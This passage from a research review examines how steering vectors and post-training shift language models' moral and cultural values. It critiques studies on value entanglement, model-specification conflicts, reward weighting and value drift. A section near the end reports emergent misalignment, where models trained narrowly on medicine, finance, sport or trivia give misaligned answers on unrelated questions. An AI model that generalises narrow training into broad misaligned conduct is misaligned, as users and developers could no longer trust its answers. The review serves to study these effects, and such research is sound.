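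The results for loyalty complicate that conclusion. The researchers had found no feature they could confidently label as loyalty. Yet in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering with the ten features nearest the loyalty direction changed the loyalty score, while steering with the whole direction had little effect. A vector can evidently raise a questionnaire score without containing anything recognisable as the value.

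The sparse vectors also reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's general ability more than the whole directions did. Yu and colleagues measured this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. At the strongest steering setting, the model's score fell by about 3.4 percentage points with the sparse vectors, compared with 0.6 or less with the whole directions. In the other three models the loss was at most 1.3 points, so the larger effects did not always come with a loss this large.

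### From care to politics

In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues looked at effects outside the moral foundations questionnaire. They steered models along a direction from authority to care, and measured Schwartz's values and answers to a single question about political ideology. If the models resemble people, steering towards care should raise universalism and benevolence, lower tradition and conformity, and make the models describe themselves as more liberal.

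The Schwartz scores moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases (76%). This is better than the 50% that random signs would give, but the 84 cases are far from independent. One of the six outcomes is the average of universalism and benevolence. The count also ignores the size of each change, so a slope of 0.001 for benevolence in the base version of Qwen2.5-14B counts as a success. At the strongest steering, that is a change of 0.0002 points on a six-point scale. The largest effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was a fall of about 0.24 points in conformity.

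Political ideology moved as predicted in only four of 14 models. In four others it was unchanged to three decimal places, and in six it moved towards conservatism. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single question is a noisy measure and that later training discourages models from stating political views. The second explanation could account for the four unchanged models, which were all instruction-tuned, but four of the six that moved towards conservatism were base models, which have not had that training. They nevertheless write in the main text that steering recovers the known link between binding foundations and conservatism.

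The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct deserve little weight in either direction. The model scored 26.45% on MMLU before any steering, about what guessing among four options would give. It is surely better than that, so reading its answers from the probabilities of the option letters probably doesn't work. The researchers read its questionnaire ratings in much the same way. Both failures among the 70 combinations came from this model, and five of its seven results for Schwartz's values and ideology had the wrong sign.

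### Compatible and opposed values

Abootorabi and colleagues came closest to the full test. They steered Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B towards each of 20 Schwartz values and measured the effect on the other 19, giving 380 off-diagonal cells per steering method. Each cell's score was the change in how often the model chose a value-laden answer over a neutral one. They then subtracted the row and column means, as in the example.

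If values transfer as Schwartz's theory predicts, the corrected effects should be most positive for neighbours on the circle and most negative for opposites. To test this, Abootorabi and colleagues sorted the pairs into ten groups by distance, averaged the effects in each group, and calculated the rank correlation between closeness and average effect. A correlation of 1 means that the average effect falls with each increase in distance.

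In Qwen, transfer scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.83 for methods that build vectors from differences in activations, and from 0.08 to 0.20 for methods that optimise a vector for its effect on the output. In Llama, the first group scored from 0.43 to 0.99, while the second had negative scores, meaning that opposed values tended to gain more than neighbouring ones. Stronger steering does not seem to explain the whole difference. In Qwen, one method from each group raised the steered value by almost the same amount (9.7 and 9.6 points), but the activation-difference method had a transfer score of 0.33 and the optimised one 0.08.

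With only ten groups, though, 0.33 is not distinguishable from zero. Most groups are averages of 40 pairs, so a score of 0.99 is possible even when many individual pairs move the wrong way. That score shows that the average side effect follows the circle, but it doesn't predict what steering security will do to hedonism.

The overlap between texts may have exaggerated how well the vectors fit the circle, and it could affect this test too. An argument that crowdworkers labelled with both kinds of benevolence could help build the vector for one and then appear in the test for the other. Using each argument only to build vectors or only to test them would rule this out.

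Abootorabi and colleagues say that good methods lift compatible values and suppress opposing ones. The corrected matrix can't show that opposing values fell, just as the −3 in the example didn't mean that care fell. Steering could plausibly have raised all 20 scores together. The "neutral" answers were mostly objections written by a language model, which disputed a proposal's costs, evidence or side effects, and steering towards almost any value might make a model prefer the human argument to the objection. Publishing the uncorrected averages for neighbouring and opposing values would show whether any value fell.

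### Two cultural axes

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) report uncorrected effects for a simpler case in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, which uses the two axes of the long-running international World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. They turned ten survey questions into 600 dilemmas with two options each. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the policy.

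The models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, all instruction-tuned. The researchers found a direction for each axis by difference in means, steered along it, and measured entanglement as

E = movement along the other axis / movement along the steered axis.

Ideal control would give an E of 0. E was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen, so the unintended change was about three quarters as large as the intended one. Adding a prompt that described a person from a particular country lowered E to 0.53 in Llama, but only to 0.73 in Gemma and 0.74 in Qwen.

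Dang and colleagues note that the two axes also correlate across countries, at .474, and suggest that the models mirror this dependency. If so, a model that matches people should show some spill-over. But the ratio ignores direction, so it would be just as high if the second axis moved opposite to the human pattern. The paths on their map suggest that the axes did move together, perhaps more tightly than in people, though this comparison is loose because a ratio of distances and a correlation are different measures.

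Part of the coupling may come from the survey questions. The question about abortion counts towards the traditional axis, and the one about homosexuality counts towards the survival axis. Steering that made a model generally more permissive about sex and family life would change both scores, even if the model kept tradition and survival separate. Reporting the effect on each of the ten questions would show whether these two questions account for much of the coupling.

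### Personas against single features

A researcher can also steer a model by telling it to play a role instead of adding a direction. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, compared role prompts with steering sparse features in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT. The role prompts gave the model a name, gender, job and personality type. To steer with features, they took the 25 most active on the words "your values" in the prompt and multiplied the strength of each by 100, one at a time.

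The study measured 17 values with yes-or-no questions. The list includes empathy, achievement and religion, but also items that few people would call values, such as anxiety disorder. On average, a role prompt shifted 14.6 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, while a single feature shifted 4.3 in Gemma and 4.2 in Llama.

Kang and colleagues conclude that features are more precise. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't match the two methods for strength, and a weaker intervention can have fewer side effects just because it is weaker. A fair comparison would adjust each method until it moved the target value by the same amount, and then count the side effects.

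The counts are also hard to reconcile with other figures in the paper. If role prompts changed 14.6 of Gemma's 17 values, then whenever one value changed, each of the others should have changed at least 85% of the time, but the reported rates are between 56% and 69%. Perhaps the counts and rates come from different sets of questions, which could explain the gap because a score based on fewer answers is less likely to change.

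Telling a model to hold a value wasn't reliably more effective than either method. In Gemma, the best features raised values more effectively than an explicit instruction did but lowered them less effectively, while in Llama the reverse was true.

### Why the same push fails on some questions

Steering often changes an average without changing every answer. Suppose a model faces three questions about loyalty, and the log odds of the loyal answer are −3, −0.5 and 1. If steering adds 1 to each, the probabilities of the loyal answer rise from 0.05 to 0.12, from 0.38 to 0.62, and from 0.73 to 0.88. Only the second answer flips, because only its probability crosses 0.5.

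A value can therefore look resistant to steering because the test questions are far from the point where the model's answer would change. This also explains some of the general differences between columns in the matrix. Researchers who count changed answers will find care easier to raise than authority if a larger share of the care questions are close calls.

Some answers move the wrong way, which close calls can't explain. Kang and colleagues found that when a feature changed answers within one value, about one in five changes went in the opposite direction. One possible reason is that a loyalty direction averages over different cases, such as family and country in the earlier example, so it may push the wrong way on a question that sets country against family.

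The effects of steering also depend on the setting of the question. When Dang and colleagues steered Qwen along the axis from survival to self-expression, the effects in workplace and legal dilemmas were opposite and partly cancelled out, so the overall average made the steering look weak. In Gemma, the same kind of steering had large effects on the traditional-secular axis, especially in legal dilemmas.

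Steering more strongly doesn't reliably work where weaker steering has failed. In the cultural study, the effect levelled off as the strength increased. In Qwen3.5-9B, Abootorabi and colleagues found that the share of value-laden answers peaked at a moderate strength and then declined. If steering along a direction doesn't change the answer to a question at that strength, it may not change it at any strength.

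### Ratings, letters and yes or no

None of these experiments gave a steered model a task and watched what it did.

| Study | Models | What the researchers measured | Other values measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 14 models, 7 to 70 billion parameters | expected ratings on questionnaires | Schwartz's values and ideology, but not the other foundations |
| Abootorabi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B | choice between two written answers | the other 19 values |
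| Dang and colleagues | three models, 3 to 4 billion parameters | probability of option A or B | the other axis |
| Kang and colleagues | Gemma-2B-IT, Llama3-8B-IT | a short thought, then yes or no | the other 16 values |

Only Kang and colleagues had the models write anything before answering, and their answers did not match the written thought in 15 to 20% of cases, with or without steering. Yu and colleagues changed the activation at a single token and examined the next token. In a long reply, a model would produce hundreds of tokens under steering, so small side effects could accumulate, or the model could recover from them as it wrote.

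A value questionnaire also can't detect some side effects of steering. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not comprehensively measure changes in refusals, bias or toxicity. A more direct test would give a steered model requests in which helping someone means breaking a rule, then measure how often it breaks the rule, how often it refuses, and whether either rate depends on who is asking.

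### Can researchers predict the side effects?

Before steering care, a developer would like to know whether authority will fall. The simplest predictor is the angle between the two directions, which determines the immediate side effect. A researcher could test whether the angle also predicts the change in answers by correlating the cosine for each of the 190 pairs of values with the transfer between them.

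Abootorabi and colleagues compared 14 combinations of method and model, and found that methods whose vectors fitted Schwartz's circle better also tended to have transfer closer to what the theory predicts (rank correlation 0.84). The gain on the steered value predicted transfer almost as well (0.78). With only 14 cases, the difference between these figures means very little, though the gap was wider (0.18) on a second measure of transfer. The result may help a researcher choose a steering method, but it doesn't show which other values will move when one is steered.

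Kang and colleagues tried to predict individual side effects with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one value to another means that changing the first changes the second. They built it with the Peter-Clark algorithm, which starts by linking every pair of values, then removes the link between any two that are statistically independent when some of the others are held fixed. For example, if empathy and achievement are related only through resilience, they will be independent among cases with the same resilience, so the algorithm removes their link. It then uses the patterns of dependence and independence to determine the direction of some arrows.

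The data were 2,525 sets of answers, from 101 roles combined with 25 features. The researchers then tested the graph on 25 new roles and new questions. Each time a value changed, they checked whether the values downstream of it in the graph had changed too.

| Model and method | Downstream values that changed | Other values that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role prompts | 69% | 56% |
| Gemma, sparse features | 57% | 51% |
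| Llama, role prompts | 57% | 47% |
| Llama, sparse features | 74% | 46% |

The graph helps predict which values will change in all four rows, but often only slightly. For features in Gemma, knowing that a value is downstream raises the estimated chance that it will change from 51% to 57%. About half of the values that should have stayed the same changed anyway. Some of these changes may be noise, since any difference in the average answer counts as a change. Without steering, repeating the questions in different words that keep their meaning would show how often scores change anyway.

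The arrows are doubtful because the standard algorithm assumes that no hidden cause affects several values at once, and a role prompt is such a cause. Telling a model that it is a nurse could directly raise both empathy and resilience, and the graph might then contain an arrow between them even though neither affects the other. Kang and colleagues themselves attribute some of the unexpected changes to prompts and features acting directly on several values.

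The theory of human values did surprisingly badly in their comparison. GPT-4o drew a second graph using Schwartz's ideas and common sense, and the values downstream in that graph changed less often than the others in all four tests. This seems to contradict Abootorabi and colleagues, who found transfer roughly in line with Schwartz's circle. But most of the 17 values are not Schwartz's, and his theory describes which values are compatible, not which cause which. The test also counted a change in either direction as a success, so the theory got no credit for predicting that a particular value would fall rather than rise.

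The most practical way to predict steering's effects may be to steer the model on a few questions, record which values change, and assume the same will happen on others. Kang and colleagues recorded how often each feature raised, lowered or did not change each value in the training roles, then compared these proportions with those for new roles and questions. For the ten features per model in their main table, the average cosine similarity was between 0.66 and 0.99.

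These figures can be high even when the forecast is wrong. Suppose a feature raises loyalty in 20% of the training roles, lowers it in 20% of the test roles, and has no effect on the rest. The proportions raised, lowered and unchanged are (0.2, 0, 0.8) in training and (0, 0.2, 0.8) in testing. Their cosine similarity is 0.94, although the effect has reversed. A better measure would be how often the trial predicts the right direction of change, and the existing data should be enough to calculate it.

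## Can values be specified and trained separately?

Steering changes a model only while it runs. Developers usually shape a model's values by training it. They have to write down what each value requires and when another value takes priority, then teach the model each value as written. Neither task is solved. A detailed specification from OpenAI leaves some conflicts between values unsettled, and training on a narrow subject can change a model's behavior far outside that subject.

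### Why a list of values is not enough

Suppose a pharmacy's specification for its AI assistant has two instructions: care for patients, and respect the pharmacy's rules. A patient who is about to travel asks for a repeat prescription three days early, which the rules forbid. Approving the request breaks the rules, but refusing it is arguably a failure to care for the patient. Whether an assistant always approves such requests or always refuses them, there is a case that it follows the specification, so the specification doesn't determine what the assistant should do.

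A trade-off rule would settle the case. For example, the specification could require the assistant to follow the rules unless a delay would endanger the patient's health, in which case it must call a pharmacist. A strict ranking would also settle the case, but too crudely. If rules always came before care, the assistant would let a patient go without insulin rather than issue it a day early.

Writing a separate rule for every pair of values becomes impractical as the number of values grows. Five moral foundations make only ten pairs, but the 3,307 values that Huang, Durmus and colleagues found in Claude's conversations make about 5.5 million. A specification therefore needs general principles, which can also conflict with each other.

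### A stress test of a real specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from those 3,307 values and had three language models write user requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. Adding versions in which the user already leaned towards one of the values brought the total to more than 410,000 scenarios. In one, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs.

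Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and an automated procedure scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever of the two values divides them more. If six models score 6 and six score 2, the disagreement is 2, above the study's cut-off of 1.5. More than 70,000 of the 300,000 distinct scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

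The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification, the only detailed public one they could find. Three language models judged the answers, and an answer failed if most of them rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| 1,000 scenarios from each group | At least one model fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
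| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

In some of the cases where all five failed, the specification contradicts itself. When a user asks for information that has legitimate research uses but could also help someone cause harm, answering violates the specification's safety rules and refusing violates its instruction to "assume best intentions". The pharmacy's assistant had the same problem.

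Zhang and colleagues conclude that high disagreement strongly predicts problems in the specification. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because failures of every kind are more common where models disagree. Among scenarios in which at least one model failed, all five failed in 4.6% of the random group and 6.2% of the last group, a difference that chance could easily produce. Disagreement is a good way to find difficult requests, but people still have to read them to tell whether the specification or the models are at fault.

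The judges also disagreed about what the specification means. Pairs of judges agreed on 68 to 77% of answers. In one case, a user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged this compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out established theories violated factual accuracy. A specification has to define each value, such as accuracy, as well as how it trades off against others.

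### Asking for exact amounts

A specification could also state how strongly a model should express each value. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VALUEFLOW* by prompting ten models, without training them. They asked each model to answer as a person whose support for certain values was rated from −2 (strongly rejects) to +2 (strongly values), and compared the answers with the model's usual ones.

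Similar values combined almost additively, so asking for one at +2 and another at +1 changed the answers in roughly that ratio. With opposed values, the models tended to follow one instruction at the expense of the other. When told to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, for example, they often showed a sharp drop in one and little change or a slight rise in the other.

When a prompt set five values at once, the value set to +2 largely determined the result. If universalism was at +2, for example, conformity could fall even though the prompt asked for more of it. Kim and colleagues tested only five pairs of values per theory, so these patterns are tentative. They suggest that a model can treat a precise list of strengths as an instruction to express the strongest value on the list.

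### Separate rewards and a weighted sum

To train a model on two values, a developer can build a separate reward for each. One set of comparisons records which of two answers shows more care, another records which is fairer, and a reward model learns to score answers from each set. Training then favours answers with a high total

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂,

where r₁ is the reward for care, r₂ is the reward for fairness, and the developer chooses the weights.

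Changing the weights has little effect if the same answers score well on both values. Suppose both rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and a joint normal distribution across the possible answers. Selecting answers by R then raises each reward in proportion to its correlation with R. The table shows the relative gains for the same strength of selection:

| Weights (care, fairness) | Gains if the rewards are uncorrelated | Gains if they correlate at 0.8 |
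|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | care 1.00, fairness 0 | care 1.00, fairness 0.80 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | care 0.71, fairness 0.71 | care 0.95, fairness 0.95 |
| 0, 1 | care 0, fairness 1.00 | care 0.80, fairness 1.00 |
| 1, −0.8 | care 0.78, fairness −0.62 | care 0.60, fairness 0 |

If care and fairness have a correlation of 0.8, a developer who trains only for care still gets 80% of the largest possible gain in fairness. To raise care without changing fairness, the developer has to penalise fairness, which reduces the gain in care to 60% of its maximum. Separating the values this way depends on the few answers that score differently on care and fairness. If the correlation were 1, there would be no such answers, and no choice of weights could separate the values. The developer would need new data, such as kind but unfair answers that advise a teacher to raise one unhappy pupil's grade.

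A weighted sum also can't favour every compromise. Suppose three answers score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on care and respect for rules. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, the middle answer always totals 4, while one of the others totals at least 5. Training would therefore favour a one-sided answer even if the specification required a compromise. Fixed weights can't express the pharmacy's trade-off rule either. That rule gives care priority only when a patient's health is at risk, so the reward would have to depend on the situation.

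### What ordinary training data teach

Post-training usually consists of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama-3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through both stages. They repeatedly asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

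Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly, even though its data were meant to teach them to follow instructions. Fine-tuning Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, instead raised its probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. The models learned these stances from their data, in which 72% of the WildChat examples on these topics were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

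Bhatia and colleagues report that preference optimisation on two popular datasets then caused "minimal to no" change, because the preferred and rejected answers differed mainly in style. "Minimal to no" seems too strong, since one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. But their explanation is plausible, and it describes an extreme case of the problem with correlated rewards. If both answers in a pair express the same values, comparing them gives no information about which values to prefer.

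They therefore wrote 9,453 new pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were marked as preferred, Llama-3-3B's support for immigration rose by 53 points with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and by 15 with a variant called SimPO. It didn't rise with PPO, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, though weakening this penalty allowed larger changes. A developer therefore can't use the preference data alone to predict what a model will learn.

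These results concern stances on topics, which are only loosely related to moral dimensions. Support for immigration, for example, might reflect care, fairness or the goal of economic growth. Training on Alpaca also made models more supportive on other topics, which could come from a general tendency to agree, like the one that distorts questionnaire results.

### Training on one value and measuring the rest

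Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, come closer to the experiment that a developer would want. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to give less weight to power and measured all ten of Schwartz's values before and after, using the model's ratings of actions in everyday scenarios. For each pair of values, they calculated how strongly the changes correlated across scenarios, and combined these correlations R into one measure of coupling:

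coupling = √(sum of all R²) / √(number of values).

DPO raised the score on the trained value by at most 0.125, on a scale from −1 to 1, and coupling rose from 0.122 to 0.158. Supervised fine-tuning hardly worked, with gains between −0.081 and 0.029. The paper describes the increases in coupling that accompanied these gains as modest for supervised fine-tuning and much steeper for DPO, whose gain it calls comparable or higher. This contrast deserves little weight because supervised fine-tuning produced almost no gain.

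The coupling is also weaker than the word "tax" suggests. The reported figures are possible only if the sum leaves out each value's correlation with itself. On that reading, a coupling of 0.12 among ten values corresponds to a typical correlation of √(10 × 0.12² / 90), or 0.04, so changes in one value barely predict changes in another in the same scenario.

Coupling can be low even when training changes the other values. If training lowered power and achievement by 0.1 each in every scenario, there would be no variation to correlate, and the measure would miss the side effect. Chen and Shen define a second measure that would detect it, the average change in each value divided by the gain on the trained value. Their main results report coupling instead, so they don't show how much the other nine values changed.

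### When narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can make it behave badly on subjects that the training never covered, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) cites Betley and colleagues' demonstration of this effect as a reason to use prompts wherever they are enough to change a value, and to train only where they aren't.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three models that were misaligned after narrow training on medicine, finance or sport. On questions outside their training subject, the medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sport model 27.3%. Training on finance or sport also shifted the models towards misaligned answers written by the medical model, by about as much as the medical training did. This suggests that different narrow datasets produce a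 similar general change.

The exact misalignment rates may be unreliable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that they change substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers, and that they don't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. It therefore compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) gives scores on the MFQ-2 for models that became misaligned after training on trivia. These are averages over three model sizes:

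| Models | Care | Proportionality | Authority | Loyalty | Equality | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.43 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Misaligned | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.12 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

All six averages changed sign, and each new score is within 0.07 of −0.5 times the original. A single partial reversal of the models' answers therefore describes the table about as well as six separate changes would. The sign changes for equality and purity mean little, because those scores were close to zero and varied a lot. The other four scores could have moved together because the training affected something the foundations share, or because the models learned to give the opposite of the expected answer.

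Misalignment from narrow training spreads unevenly, and a developer may be able to predict some of the spread. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations on test questions before the narrow training. These activations helped predict how well aligned the answers to each question would be afterwards.

Preventing narrow fine-tuning from causing broad misalignment is harder. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tried changing the pretraining text, but all four of its models still became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training generalises so widely.

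### What instruction tuning does to the geometry

Instruction tuning trains a model for many purposes at once, so comparing base and instruction-tuned versions shows how ordinary post-training affects the way a model's values are arranged. Yu and colleagues compared seven such pairs, using Reddit posts to measure how far each moral foundation is separated from breaches of social convention.

The effects differed by model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the separation for care grew by 0.35 standard deviations, and in Mistral-7B the separation for sanctity grew by 0.25. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five foundations became less separable, by 0.09 to 0.34. The declines were mostly smaller in the larger Qwen models, and no foundation in Llama-3.1-70B changed by more than 0.14.

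The method probably exaggerates the declines. Yu and colleagues compared both versions at the layer where the base model separated the foundation best. Any other version is likely to do worse at a layer chosen because the base model did well there, and the instruction-tuned model may do best at a different layer. The increase for care in Llama-3.1-8B is more convincing because it goes against this bias.

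Llama-3.1-70B also changed, although its separation stayed stable. The share of layers where posts about a foundation scored below the baseline fell from 25% to 3%, nearly as large a drop as in the 8B model.

Instruction tuning also changed how strongly steering affected questionnaire scores. The four Qwen base models responded two to four times as strongly as their instruction-tuned versions. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest steering setting changed scores by about 0.08 points before instruction tuning and about 0.28 points after it.

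Abootorabi and colleagues found a more consistent decline in Qwen3.5-9B, whose value vectors fit Schwartz's circle less well after instruction tuning under every method they compared. The rank correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.33 for sparse features, their best method, and from 0.46 to 0.24 for difference in means. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since a new sample of texts had lowered the best figure only to 0.45.

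They suggest that post-training conflicts with rich internal representations of values. For sparse features, however, the gap between the average cosine similarity of closely related values and that of opposing values was almost the same before tuning (0.395) and after (0.393). The tuned model still represented the broad oppositions, but its finer ordering of the values fitted the theory less well.

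### Why conduct can stay the same

A change in geometry doesn't necessarily change what a model does, because later layers can adjust to it. Suppose a base model represents care as (1, 0) and loyalty as (0, 1), and its later layers use the first number to judge care and the second to judge loyalty. After training, care is still (1, 0) but loyalty is now (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine between them has risen from 0 to 0.6.

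If the later layers now calculate the care score as the first number minus 0.75 times the second, a text about care (1, 0) scores 1 and a text about loyalty (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. If they calculate the loyalty score as 1.25 times the second number, the care text scores 0 and the loyalty text scores 1. The model's judgments are exactly the same as before, but a researcher who looked only at the cosine would report that care and loyalty had partly merged.

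A model's behavior can also change while the geometry stays the same. Training might leave both directions unchanged but alter the last layers so that the model refuses more requests, or puts loyalty first whenever the two values conflict. The steering results are another reason for caution, because some vectors that didn't fit Schwartz's circle at all raised a value about as well as others did.

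Researchers could test this directly by giving the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model the same dilemmas and comparing their choices with the changes in their geometry. They could read the probability of each option, so the base model wouldn't need to follow instructions well. Qwen2.5-7B would be a good model to start with. If both versions made the same choices between care and loyalty, its loss of separation would have little effect on how it resolves such conflicts.
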